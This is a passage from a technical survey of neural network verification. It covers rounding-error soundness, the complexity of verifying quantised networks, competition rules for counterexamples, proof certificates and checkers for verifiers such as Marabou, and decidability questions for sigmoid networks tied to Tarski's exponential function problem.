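The factor 2^−24 is a rational constant and absolute values are definable in LRA, so this bound is an LRA formula. Products of a weight and a value have a similar bound, with a tiny extra term for results near 0. If a query replaces every exact operation with such a constraint, r may take any value in a small range that includes the machine's result. An "unsatisfiable" answer then holds for the program too, but a "satisfiable" answer may be a false alarm, as with any relaxation.

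In *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP*, Yang, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2024) build bounds on rounding errors into an abstract version of the network and verify that version exactly by integer programming. The method has so far handled only small networks. Murray reports that its tests used images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels and networks about a tenth the size of those in the Lipschitz experiments.

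Bound propagation can include rounding errors as well. In *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020) replace every coefficient of a bound with an interval and widen each sum to cover every order of addition and every rounding mode. This doubles the memory use, more than doubles the number of operations, and rules out the standard linear algebra libraries. The extra width accumulates from layer to layer and can make the bounds useless. When Murray ran the 32-bit version of this tool on five image classifiers, it verified almost nothing on four of them.

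Murray's own method charges for rounding only once, at the output. It starts from a *Lipschitz constant*, a number L such that the margin between two classes changes by at most L·d when the input moves by a distance d. Over the reals, an input is robust within radius ε if its margin exceeds L·ε for every competing class. The machine version of the network has no useful constant of this kind, because rounding can make the output jump between two neighbouring inputs. The proof therefore passes through the real network:

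1. The real margin at the input x is at least the machine's margin minus an error bound E1.
2. The real margin at any other point within radius ε is lower by at most L·ε.
3. The machine's margin at that point is at least the real margin minus an error bound E2.

The network is robust around x if the margin the machine computes at x exceeds L·ε + E1 + E2. The error bounds E1 and E2 are calculated layer by layer from input to output, because each layer can magnify the error it receives and adds its own. A separate check rules out overflow. The bounds hold for any order of summation. The proof assistant Rocq has checked the theory, but not the Python program that applies it.

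The table gives the percentage of test inputs that Murray could certify for six 32-bit networks. The last column uses a tighter margin, obtained by also running each network in 64-bit numbers.

| Task | Assuming real arithmetic | With error margin | With tighter margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| handwritten digits | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| items of clothing | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| small photographs | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
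| particle physics data | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| characters, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| characters, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

The network for photographs lost the most because its input vector was 207 times as long as the radius. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, and the allowance for them has to fit alongside L·ε. The network for 62 classes of characters has the same hidden layers but lost little, because its input vector was only 35 times as long as the radius.

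The margin did not reduce the number of inputs certified for 64-bit networks, but for 16-bit networks it was so large that the method certified none. Each certificate took between 2 and 16 milliseconds on a laptop, after an initial calculation that took at most a few minutes per network. Unlike a solver, the method proves only robustness, measured by Euclidean distance, and gives no counterexample when it fails.

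### How hard quantised verification is

*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that whether exact reasoning is harder for machine numbers than for real numbers depends on what counts as the input to the problem and on the language used to state the property. In 2021, Henzinger and colleagues had proved that a version of the problem with machine numbers is hard for PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE contains NP, and most researchers believe that it is larger, so the result seemed to confirm that machine numbers are harder to reason about.

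They distinguish three kinds of ReLU network. A *rational* network has fractions as weights and computes exactly. A *quantised* network has machine numbers of a given precision as weights. A *dynamically quantised* network has fractions as weights, but the problem specifies the precision at which to run it. Properties are either conjunctions of linear constraints or bit-vector formulas, which can refer to single bits.

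| Network | Linear constraints | Bit-vector formulas |
|---|---|---|
| rational | NP-complete | not applicable |
| quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| dynamically quantised, fixed-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| dynamically quantised, floating-point with a fixed exponent size | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| dynamically quantised, any floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard |

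Proving that verification is in NP is simpler for quantised networks than for networks over the reals. One guesses an input, runs the network and checks the property. The input is short because it has the same precision as the weights. The hardness proof reuses the construction that turns a logic problem into a network, since the network's weights are 0, 1, −1 and 1/2, which any reasonable machine format can represent exactly.

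The argument about short inputs fails under dynamic quantisation. A precision of one million bits takes only 20 binary digits to write down, so an input that solves the problem can be exponentially longer than the problem's description. Alsmann and colleagues argue that with linear constraints a short solution is always enough, as it is for linear programs, although they say little about why rounding preserves this. Bit-vector formulas have no such bound, so for these they use automata that read numbers bit by bit, as Bollig's automata do for LRA. The automaton for a network has exponentially many states, but a program can search it without storing it, so polynomial memory is enough.

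Floating-point addition is harder to handle because the automaton has to line up two numbers with different exponents and store all the digits in between. If the exponent size is fixed, the number of digits is constant. Otherwise, the best known upper bound is nondeterministic exponential time, and nobody knows whether the problem is that hard.

Alsmann and colleagues attribute the jump from NP to PSPACE to the richer language for properties and not to quantisation. Their table suggests that the jump requires both, since bit-vector formulas do not raise the complexity when the precision is fixed along with the weights, as it usually is for a network on a known chip. They infer that sound tools for quantised networks are feasible without asymptotic overhead, but problems in the same complexity class can have very different running times. Floating-point and bit-vector solvers can handle only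 small networks, which is better evidence of how they perform in practice.

### Counterexamples near the boundary

The yearly competition has to judge answers from tools that round differently. Until 2025 the organisers accepted a counterexample that missed the query's constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changed for 2026 because a tolerance on the inputs enlarges the region the query describes, which makes it a different query.

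Query A, for example, is unsatisfiable for inputs between 0 and 1. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs, a tool may accept the point (1.00005, 0), whose output is 1.00005. One tool could then prove the property and another refute it, and both answers would count as correct.

Under the 2026 rule the input has to satisfy its constraints exactly. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, on an ordinary processor, and compare the output with the query:

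| Output of the reference run | Points for the tool | Effect on tools that answered "unsatisfiable" |
|---|---|---|
| satisfies the query exactly | full | they receive the penalty for a wrong answer |
| misses by at most 0.0001 | full | none |
| misses by more | penalty | none |

The middle row exists because a real counterexample can narrowly fail when another program recomputes it. It also lets some wrong answers earn points. For Query A, a tool could submit the input (1, 1), whose output is exactly 1, and receive full points, the same score as a tool that proved the property.

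Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run is also a rounded calculation. Fixing the software version makes the verdicts repeatable, but they still depend on that version. The competition in effect uses two interpretations of +, since most tools prove properties over the reals while the organisers check counterexamples in machine arithmetic. The network y = ReLU(x + 2^24) − 2^24 would expose the difference if its file specified 32-bit numbers. A tool that correctly proved over the reals that the network's output is at least 1/2 would lose 150 points if a competitor submitted x = 1 as a counterexample. The new query format, VNN-LIB 2.0, at least lets users declare which number type a query is about.

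## Proofs that can be checked, 2020 to 2026

Anyone can check an answer of "satisfiable" by running the input that comes with it through the network. An answer of "unsatisfiable" covers infinitely many inputs and comes with no such evidence, so people have to trust the program that produced it.

Trust in a neural network verifier is hard to justify. Several tools gave wrong answers in the 2026 competition, and leading verifiers such as α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT have about 20,000 lines of code each. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, considers it close to infeasible to prove a mature verifier correct. The developers of SMT solvers faced the same problem and avoided it by having the solver return a *certificate* that a much smaller program, the *proof checker*, can check. If the solver makes a mistake, the checker rejects the certificate, so people only have to trust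 the checker.

### Farkas' lemma

The certificates for neural networks rely on Farkas' lemma, which says that one can refute any unsatisfiable conjunction of linear constraints by adding the constraints up. Write each constraint as t ≤ c or t < c, where t is a weighted sum of variables and c is a number, and count an equation as two opposite inequalities. The conjunction is unsatisfiable exactly when there are non-negative multipliers for the constraints such that

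- all variables cancel in the sum, and
- what remains is false, such as 0 ≤ −1 or 0 < 0.

One direction is easy to prove. If some values satisfied every constraint, they would also satisfy the sum of the constraints after each was multiplied by a non-negative number. But that sum is 0 ≤ −1, which no values satisfy.

The other direction follows from applying Fourier–Motzkin elimination to an unsatisfiable conjunction. To combine a lower and an upper bound on x, the method divides each constraint by the absolute value of its coefficient of x and adds the results. Every constraint it produces is therefore a sum of non-negative multiples of the original constraints. When no variables are left, only comparisons between numbers remain, and at least one is false because elimination preserves unsatisfiability. The multipliers that produce this false comparison are the ones the lemma requires.

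Once the bounds on x2 have settled the second and third units, Query A has one case for each phase of the first unit. These multipliers refute both cases:

| Constraint | Multiplier if the first unit is active | Multiplier if it is inactive |
|---|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x2 ≤ 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −y < −1 | 1 | 1 |
| y − v1 − x2 = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| z1 − x1 + x2 = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| v1 − z1 = 0 | 1 | does not apply |
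| v1 = 0 | does not apply | 1 |

In both columns the variables cancel and the right-hand sides add up to 0. Since one of the constraints is strict, the sum is the contradiction 0 < 0. Checking this takes a few additions, no matter how long the solver took to find the multipliers.

### A proof in the shape of the search

In 2022 Isac, Barrett and colleagues knew of no neural network verifier that could prove its "unsatisfiable" answers, so they added this ability to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. The proof is a tree that mirrors the search. Each branching point is a case split on a ReLU, and each leaf contains multipliers that prove the linear constraints of that case have no solution.

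Marabou stores a query as a list of equations and a lower and an upper bound for each variable. A leaf therefore needs only one multiplier per equation, which may be negative. The checker adds up the multiplied equations and calculates the largest value the left-hand side can take within the bounds. If this value is below 0, the equation cannot hold. Because the bounds are not strict, the active case of Query A uses y ≥ 1.1 in place of y > 1. Multiplying each of its three equations by −1 and adding them gives x1 − y = 0, which cannot hold because x1 − y is at most 1 − 1.1 = −0.1.

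The simplex method produces these multipliers as it runs. Pivoting only adds multiples of equations to one another, so every row of the tableau is a combination of the original equations. If each original equation has an extra variable of its own, one can read the multipliers off the row's coefficients for those variables.

Bounds that the solver tightens during the search require more bookkeeping. A run can tighten thousands of them, and most are not used in the final contradiction. Marabou therefore stores two vectors of multipliers for each variable, one for deriving its current lower bound from the bounds given at the start and one for deriving its upper bound. When it tightens a bound using other tightened bounds, it combines their vectors. After a case split, it treats the new bounds as given in that branch.

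Some bounds follow from a ReLU but not from any sum of equations. The proof records such a bound as a *lemma*, which consists of multipliers for the bound it came from and the name of a rule from a fixed list. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its input is at most 5. By another rule, if the input is at most 0, the output is 0. In Query A, z3 = −x2 and x2 ≥ 0 give z3 ≤ 0 by addition, and this rule then gives v3 = 0. The second unit would need either another case split or a further rule that v − z = 0 whenever z ≥ 0.

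A program checks a proof by walking through the tree. It confirms that the root matches the query, that each split covers both phases of a ReLU, that each lemma follows a permitted rule, and that the multipliers at each leaf give a contradiction. It needs no division, which helps limit rounding errors.

These proofs can be very long. Every satisfiable query has a short proof. If every unsatisfiable query had one too, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, and whether they are is a major open problem.

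Isac and colleagues tested four ACAS Xu properties on all 45 networks, and Marabou found 113 of the 180 queries unsatisfiable. The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 13,000 per proof. Producing them added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them took 66.5% less time than solving the queries. The 5.7% does not include the time lost by switching off the bound-tightening methods that could not yet produce proofs. Marabou also simplified each query before the proof began, and the checker did not verify that step.

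The checker rejected 77 leaves, spread over 16 queries, because the multipliers did not give a contradiction. The SMT solver cvc5 then refuted each of these leaves in under 20 seconds, so the verdicts had been right and only the proofs were flawed. Isac and colleagues suggest a general strategy in which a fast verifier handles most cases and a precise SMT solver settles the few small ones that cause numerical trouble.

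### Making the proofs smaller

Marabou adds a lemma to the proof whenever a ReLU tightens a bound, whether or not the lemma is ever needed. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, remove unnecessary lemmas in two steps after each leaf:

1. They add up the equations at the leaf and note which bounds the sum uses. A variable with a positive coefficient uses its upper bound, and one with a negative coefficient uses its lower bound. Lemmas behind other bounds are irrelevant to this leaf. The program repeats the analysis for the lemmas that remain, since they may depend on earlier lemmas.
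2. They use up any slack. Suppose the sum is at most −2, and one lemma lowered a bound with coefficient 1 from 1 to 0. Without the lemma the sum is at most −1, which is still a contradiction, so the leaf does not need it.

The table shows averages over the queries that every version of the program solved. Proof size is the number of leaves and lemmas, each of which has its own vector of multipliers.

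| Networks | Proof size before | Proof size after | Checking before (s) | Checking after (s) | Change in verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66.4 | 7.8 | +10.7% |
| control systems | 163,592 | 51,284 | 13.8 | 2.6 | +6.9% |
| handwritten digits | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633.5 | 266.2 | +23.9% |
| wine types | 55,343 | 34,852 | 2.7 | 1.9 | −1.9% |
| robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.32 | 0.11 | +5.4% |
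| sentences | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 | 1.0 | +1.7% |

For the digit classifier, checking the original proofs took longer than verification, which averaged 1,278 seconds. Smaller proofs also use less memory. With 16 GB, the original version ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries and answered the other 123. With only the first step, it never ran out of memory and answered 151 queries, while the other 29 reached the five-hour time limit.

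Knowing which facts a contradiction depends on also helps during the search. If the multipliers at a leaf use only some of the phases fixed on the path to it, the solver can learn a conflict clause about those phases alone. *PICID* (2025) describes a verifier that learns clauses from its proofs this way and writes the proofs in Alethe, a general SMT proof format that existing checkers can read.

### Checkers that are themselves verified

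Isac and colleagues wrote the original checker in C++ using floating-point arithmetic, so a programming mistake or a rounding error could make it accept an invalid proof.

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, replaced it with a checker that they proved correct. They had described a first version in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023). Imandra is a theorem prover in which one can write a program, run it and prove theorems about it in the same language, a subset of OCaml. The program that runs is therefore the same one that the theorem is about. The checker calculates with exact numbers of any length.

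The theorem is that if the checker accepts a proof, the query has no solution. Proving this requires only the easy direction of Farkas' lemma, that valid multipliers refute the constraints. It does not require the converse, that such multipliers exist whenever the constraints have no solution. Following earlier work in other theorem provers, the 2024 version of the paper proves the lemma for systems of linear polynomials and converts Marabou's multipliers into that form.

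The verified checker does not yet cover everything in a Marabou proof. In their 2025 paper on minimisation, Isac and colleagues list support for the proofs of ReLU lemmas as future work.

### Proofs from relaxations and abstractions

Bound propagation results can also have certificates, because multipliers can prove bounds as well as contradictions. In the running example, bound propagation derives y ≤ 3/2 from the upper edge of the triangle, v1 ≤ (z1 + 1)/2. The multipliers are 1 for this edge and 1/2 each for x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1. The checker also has to confirm that the edge is valid, which requires a separate proof because it depends on the bounds −1 ≤ z1 ≤ 1.

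*Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) works out such certificates in exact fractions and shows that a refutation with d variables needs at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers. Gokavarapu's second paper, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), designs a verifier around the idea and outlines experiments, but does not report any.

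One can also prove once that a type of relaxation is always valid, which leaves less to check in each run. For the triangle relaxation, this means proving that l < 0 < u, l ≤ z ≤ u and v = max(0, z) imply v·(u − l) ≤ u·(z − l). Because the bounds are variables here, the formula contains products of variables, so it lies outside linear real arithmetic but within Tarski's theory of the reals. Such a proof does not show that the verifier's code applies the rule correctly.

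Other verifiers replace the network with a smaller one that is easier to analyse. For the running example, one could drop the third unit, whose term −v3 is never positive. The smaller network's output v1 + v2 is at least as large as y, so if it never exceeds 1, neither does y. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)* (2025) splits the proof into two parts. An existing proof-producing verifier proves the property for the smaller network, and a new method proves that the smaller network is a sound replacement for the original. The paper presents this as preliminary work.

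### Recording only the case splits

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025), in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, avoid certificates for bounds altogether. Their format, APTP (activation pattern tree proofs), records only which phases the verifier fixed at each leaf. It looks much like SMT-LIB, and a proof for Query A needs just one assertion about the hidden units:

```
(assert (or (and (>= N_1 0))
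            (and (< N_1 0))))
```

Here N_1 stands for the input of the first unit. The proof contains no multipliers or weights. Any branch-and-bound verifier that splits on ReLUs can produce such a proof, whatever method it uses to compute bounds. Duong and colleagues adapted α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou to do so.

The checker, APTPchecker, has to do the missing work itself. It confirms that the leaves cover all cases, then gives each leaf to Gurobi as an integer program with the recorded phases fixed. Many other units may still be undecided. The median is 545 in NeuralSAT's proofs and 179 in α,β-CROWN's. A proof with no splits would leave the checker to solve the whole query.

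Duong and colleagues used 400 robustness problems on 16 networks, the largest of which had 1.7 million parameters. APTPchecker confirmed between 93.7% and 99.4% of the proofs, depending on the verifier and its settings. According to the version submitted for review, NeuralSAT and APTPchecker together verified and checked 363 problems within 1,000 seconds each, while Marabou and its own checker managed 70. Much of that gap comes from the speed of the two verifiers. A fairer test compared the checkers on 54 problems that Marabou had verified:

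| Checker | Median time (s) | Mean time (s) | Longest time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou's checker | 4 | 204 | 785 |
| APTPchecker | 3 | 9 | 38 |

The slides label the first two columns the other way round, but if the median were 204 seconds, the mean would have to be at least 102 seconds.

APTPchecker has about 800 lines of Python, so its code is easy to inspect. But its verdict also depends on Gurobi, a far larger program that rounds its calculations. Duong and colleagues suggest using several solvers to guard against errors. The Imandra checker does not rely on such a solver, but the verifier must record every multiplier in the proof, which is why Marabou's proofs are so large.

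### Testing instead of proving

Most verifiers still produce no proofs, so people look for unsound answers by testing. Ordinary benchmarks are poorly suited to this because a false "unsatisfiable" goes unnoticed unless someone finds a counterexample.

The benchmark SoundnessBench addresses this problem with networks that contain planted counterexamples and are trained to hide them from the usual search methods. The correct answer is therefore known to be "satisfiable" even when a verifier's search finds no violation, so any tool that answers "unsatisfiable" has a bug.

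A verifier can also test its own bounds. Ladner and colleagues report that ACT, a tool in the 2026 competition, runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values lie within the bounds it calculated. In the running example, a claimed bound of y ≤ 0.9 would fail on the input (1, 0), where y is 1. Such a test can expose an error even when the final verdict is right.

Both kinds of test can reveal a bug but cannot show that there are none. A verifier may pass every SoundnessBench query and still make a mistake on a network with a different layer type or larger weights. A checked proof covers the query at hand, even if the verifier has bugs elsewhere.

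### What a checked proof leaves unproved

A proof can be valid even if its formula doesn't describe the network correctly. For example, Query A is satisfiable for Bollig's second network, which has untidy weights. If a faulty converter replaced those weights with the first network's, a verifier could prove Query A unsatisfiable, and any checker using the same formula would accept the proof. APTPchecker reduces this risk by building its constraints from the network file itself, so it would have to make the same mistake to accept the proof.

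Even a correct translation usually ignores the deployed network's rounding, with exceptions such as Murray's robustness method.

The property can also be wrong. It may be too strict, like the ACAS Xu property whose violations Katz and colleagues judged acceptable. A property that is too weak is more dangerous, because a verifier may prove it and then nobody has a reason to recheck it.

Komendantskaya divides a full safety proof for a program that contains a network into three parts:

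1. The network satisfies some property of its numerical inputs and outputs.
2. Any network with that property solves the intended task, once one accounts for how the program converts real quantities into the network's inputs and its outputs back again.
3. Any solution of that task makes the whole program safe.

Verifiers and their certificates cover only the first part. In her example, a network controls the brakes of a car that follows another. The network must brake with at least strength B whenever the gap is larger than the stopping distance v²/(2B), where v is the speed at which the car is closing in. The network receives the gap and the speed scaled to numbers between −1 and 1, so the second part must show that the scaling is correct. The third part uses differential equations for the cars' motion to show that they never collide. If the road is too wet for the car to brake with strength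 B, the cars may collide even though the proof about the network remains correct.

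## Activation functions outside linear arithmetic, 2010 to 2026

Farkas multipliers, phase splits and the simplex method all require a piecewise linear network, but many networks are not. The robot arm network that Pulina and Tacchella verified in 2010 used the logistic (sigmoid) function, and the transformers behind current language models multiply computed values together. A query about such a network is still a first-order formula, but linear real arithmetic (LRA) cannot express it exactly, and a richer theory may have no decision procedure.

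### The theory that each function needs

| Functions | Theory that can define them | Is there a decision procedure? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, absolute value, maximum | LRA | yes |
| x², x/(1 + \|x\|), the product of two computed values | reals with + and · | yes, by Tarski's theorem |
| sigmoid, tanh, softmax, NLReLU | reals with +, · and e^x | unknown |
| sine | reals with +, ·, e^x, sine and the constants π and ln 2 | no |

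A function belongs in the second row if a polynomial equation describes it. For example, v = x/(1 + |x|) can be written as v·(1 + |x|) = x. Solutions in this theory can be irrational, as in x·x = 2.

The sigmoid's output v on input z satisfies the exponential equation v·(1 + e^z) = e^z, and tanh satisfies a similar one. NLReLU uses a logarithm, with NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1). Softmax, as Bollig defines it, turns a list of scores x_i into a probability distribution by dividing each e^(x_i) by the sum of these exponentials.

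Adding sine to real arithmetic makes its first-order theory undecidable. Sine is 0 exactly at the whole multiples of π, so a formula can define the whole numbers, and Church's undecidability result applies.

Softmax and the sigmoid are difficult to handle inside a network, but a query can often leave them out if they appear only in the last layer. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the class with the highest score also has the highest probability, and one can state robustness in terms of the scores. Similarly, a sigmoid output exceeds 1/2 exactly when its input is positive.

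### Tarski's exponential function problem

Tarski asked whether the theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication stays decidable when one adds e^x. Alex Wilkie and Angus Macintyre came closest to an answer in 1996. Berarducci and Gallinaro retell the history in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (2026).

Quantifier elimination, Tarski's method, fails here because some formulas have no quantifier-free equivalent. Wilkie proved that every formula is equivalent to one that has only ∃ in front of a quantifier-free part. The quantifier-free part can then be reduced to a single equation. For example, p ≥ 0 means that p = w² for some w, "p = 0 and q = 0" means p² + q² = 0, and "p = 0 or q = 0" means p·q = 0. The remaining problem is to decide whether a polynomial in x1, …, xn and e^(x1), …, e^(xn) is 0 for some real values of the variables.

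Macintyre and Wilkie showed that an algorithm for this question would make the whole theory decidable, and that such an algorithm exists if *Schanuel's conjecture* is true. The obstacle is recognising when a number is exactly 0. If a number is not 0, computing enough of its digits will show this, but no number of digits can prove that a number is 0.

Schanuel's conjecture limits the ways in which such an expression can equal 0. Suppose a sum of rational multiples of the numbers z1, …, zn is 0 only when all the multiples are 0. The conjecture is that at least n of the 2n numbers z1, …, zn, e^(z1), …, e^(zn) are then algebraically independent, meaning that they satisfy no polynomial equation with rational coefficients except trivial ones such as 0 = 0. For 1 and e, the four numbers are 1, e, e and e^e, so e and e^e would have to be independent. Lindemann and Weierstrass proved the case in which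 every z is a solution of a polynomial equation with rational coefficients, as *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture* (2026) explains.

Berarducci and Gallinaro describe the decision procedure more simply. Their axioms are those of an ordered field with a function exp that is its own derivative and satisfies exp(0) = 1, plus the requirement that every non-empty, bounded set defined by a formula has a least upper bound. If Schanuel's conjecture holds for real numbers, these axioms are complete, so a program can decide every sentence by listing all proofs, as it can for Tarski's theory.

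Anyone could run this program today. The real numbers satisfy the axioms, so every answer it gives is correct whether or not the conjecture is true. The conjecture is needed only to guarantee that the program always stops.

Tarski's question was still open in late 2026. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (September 2026) describes decidability as a conjecture, and D'Aquino and Eterović still had to assume Schanuel's conjecture to prove the main theorem of *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (November 2026). Macintyre and Wilkie proved that decidability is equivalent to a weak form of Schanuel's conjecture, so a positive answer to Tarski's question would settle a hard problem in number theory. If the weak form is false, no decision procedure exists.

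### Verification is as hard as Tarski's problem

Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that verification is decidable for networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU units if and only if the theory of the real numbers with e^x is decidable.

One direction has a short proof. Given a decision procedure for the real numbers with e^x, one replaces each unit with its equation, such as v·(1 + e^z) = e^z for a sigmoid unit with input z and output v, and runs the procedure. The same argument covers networks that use only some of the four functions.

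For the other direction, suppose that a verifier can decide every query about such networks. The proof shows that queries can express multiplication and enough of the exponential function:

1. *Logarithm.* For x ≥ 1, NLReLU(x − 1) equals ln x. For x between 0 and 1, a query can run a unit backwards by asking for an input a with σ(a) = x and an input b with tanh(b) = x. Then a − 2b + NLReLU(x) = ln x. For x = 1/2, for instance, a is 0, b is about 0.549 and NLReLU(x) is about 0.405, which gives −0.693, the logarithm of 1/2.
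2. *Multiplication.* For positive numbers, c = a·b means ln c = ln a + ln b. Case distinctions cover zero and negative numbers.
3. *A restricted exponential.* The equation y = e^(1/(1 + x²)) means that ln y·(1 + x²) = 1, which uses only the logarithm and multiplication.

Isac and colleagues use this restricted function because nobody knew how to compute the purely existential formula that Wilkie's theorem guarantees for e^x itself. Macintyre and Wilkie had shown how to compute such a formula for the restricted function, and that deciding the restricted theory is enough to decide the full one.

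The logarithm in step 1 needs NLReLU, which is much less common than the other three functions. Isac and colleagues left networks without NLReLU to future work, so their theorem does not show that verifying networks with only sigmoid or tanh units is as hard as Tarski's problem.

Some of these networks are certainly verifiable. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer. The reason is easiest to see when the property restricts inputs and outputs separately. Take

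y = σ(x) + σ(2·x), with 0 ≤ x ≤ 1,

and ask whether y can reach 3/2. With u = e^x, the query becomes

1 ≤ u ≤ e ∧ u/(u + 1) + u²/(u² + 1) ≥ 3/2.

Multiplying out the fractions turns this into a formula of Tarski's theory, except for the constant e. The formula can still be decided because e is transcendental, so computing enough digits settles every comparison. The query is satisfiable, since y is about 1.61 at x = 1. With a second hidden layer, expressions such as e^(u/(u + 1)) appear, and the substitution no longer removes the exponential.

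### Turning a property into one more output

The second theorem of Isac and colleagues concerns approximate answers. A *reachability* problem asks how large or small a network's output can become, or whether it can reach 0. They showed that any query with a quantifier-free linear property reduces to a reachability problem for a slightly larger network. The construction adds units that compute a number which is at least 0 exactly when the property is true. If p and q are the numbers for φ and ψ, it works as follows:

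| Part of the property | New number |
|---|---|
| c1·y1 + … + ck·yk + b ≥ 0 | c1·y1 + … + ck·yk + b |
| φ ∧ ψ | −ReLU(−p) − ReLU(−q) |
| ¬φ | −p − ε |

Here ε is an extra input between 0 and 1 that must be positive. It is needed because ¬φ is the strict inequality p < 0, while reachability uses ≥. The number of added units grows linearly with the length of the property.

Isac and colleagues cite an earlier result that reachability is NP-complete if a chosen error in the output is allowed and the activation functions are Lipschitz continuous, as ReLU and the sigmoid are. Approximate verification of sigmoid networks is therefore decidable, whatever the answer to Tarski's question of whether the theory of the real numbers with exponentiation is decidable.

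In the running example, an error of 0.01 changes the answer to Query A, which asks whether the network's output y can exceed 1 on the box. The property y > 1 is ¬(1 − y ≥ 0), so the new output is y − 1 − ε. Since y is at most 1, this is always negative, and Query A is unsatisfiable. With the error, however, the question is whether the new output can reach −0.01, and it can, for y = 1 and ε = 0.01. The approximate answer is wrong because the maximum of y is exactly the query's threshold. If the query were y ≥ 1.1 instead, the new output would never exceed −0.1, and the approximate answer would be right.

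### Delta-satisfiability

Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke built this kind of error into the definition of a solver's answer in 2012. One chooses a positive number δ and weakens every constraint by it, so that t ≥ 0 becomes t ≥ −δ and t = 0 becomes |t| ≤ δ. The solver may then give one of two answers:

- "unsatisfiable", which means that the original formula has no solution
- "δ-satisfiable", which means that the weakened formula has a solution.

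A δ-complete solver reports either that a formula is unsatisfiable or that it is satisfiable once each constraint is relaxed by δ. Both answers can be true of the same formula, and the solver may then return either, so it does not need to recognise an exact zero. Gao, Avigad and Clarke proved that if every variable has a bounded range, an algorithm can always give one of the two answers, even for formulas with exponentials and sines. Such an algorithm can split the ranges into small boxes, calculate an interval for each expression on each box, and discard boxes where some constraint must fail. It can stop splitting a box once the expressions vary by less than δ on it.

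The query 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 ∧ v = σ(x) ∧ v ≥ 3/4 is unsatisfiable because σ(1) is about 0.731. With δ = 0.001, the weakened formula is also unsatisfiable, so the solver must answer "unsatisfiable". With δ = 0.02, the weakened formula has a solution, and the solver may give either answer.

A proof from a δ-complete solver is exact, but an answer of "δ-satisfiable" may be a false alarm. The user can check it by running the network or by repeating the query with a smaller δ. If the property holds with some margin, a small enough δ always leads to a proof.

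### Lines around a curve

Most specialised verifiers treat a sigmoid much as they treat an unstable ReLU, by enclosing its graph between straight lines and passing the bounds through the network. The lines are much tighter than the boxes that Pulina and Tacchella used. On an interval of length p where the curve bends only one way, two parallel lines at most about 0.012·p² apart can enclose it, whereas the boxes have height p/4. For p = 0.5, the gap between the lines is at most about 0.003, and the boxes have height 0.125. Halving the interval divides the gap by four but the box height by only two.

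If the bounds are too loose, the verifier uses branch and bound, as it does for ReLU. The difference is that a ReLU becomes exactly linear after one split, while a sigmoid never does. Take the network

y = σ(x) + σ(−x), with −1 ≤ x ≤ 1.

The network's output y is always exactly 1, but a verifier that encloses each unit separately allows y to exceed 1 by the width of the gap between its bounds, however often it splits. The verifier is sound and will eventually prove any property that holds with a margin, but it is incomplete because it can never prove that y ≤ 1. In 2023, Isac and colleagues knew of no verifier for networks with smooth activation functions that was guaranteed to stop with a correct answer.

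### General solvers with an exponential function

The signature of SMT-LIB's theory of the reals contains no exponential function, but some solvers accept one as an extension. A user can then define the sigmoid directly:

```
(define-fun sigmoid ((x Real)) Real
  (/ 1 (+ (exp (- x)) 1)))
```

These solvers include MathSAT and cvc5. They first treat exp as an unknown function, then add linear facts about it when a candidate solution violates them. For instance, the fact that exp(x) ≥ 1 + x for every x rules out a candidate with x = 1 and exp(x) = 1. An answer of "unsatisfiable" is exact, but there are infinitely many such facts and the search may never end.

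In *Leveraging Satisfiability Modulo Theory Solvers for Verification of Neural Networks*, Guidotti, Pandolfo and Pulina (2023) tested solvers on small networks trained to predict two temperatures and the torque of an electric motor from sensor readings. Each solver had one hour per query to determine whether a small change in the readings could change a prediction by more than a given amount.

| Solver | 30 queries about ReLU networks | 60 queries about sigmoid and tanh networks |
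|---|---|---|
| MathSAT | at least 26 solved | a few solved, all with sigmoid |
| cvc5 | at least 26 solved | none solved |
| Z3 and Yices 2 | at least 26 solved | not supported |

MathSAT was reliable only on the smallest sigmoid networks, which had one hidden layer of 16 units or two layers of 16 and 8. Since all four solvers did well on ReLU networks of similar size, the sigmoid's exponential accounts for most of the difference in performance.

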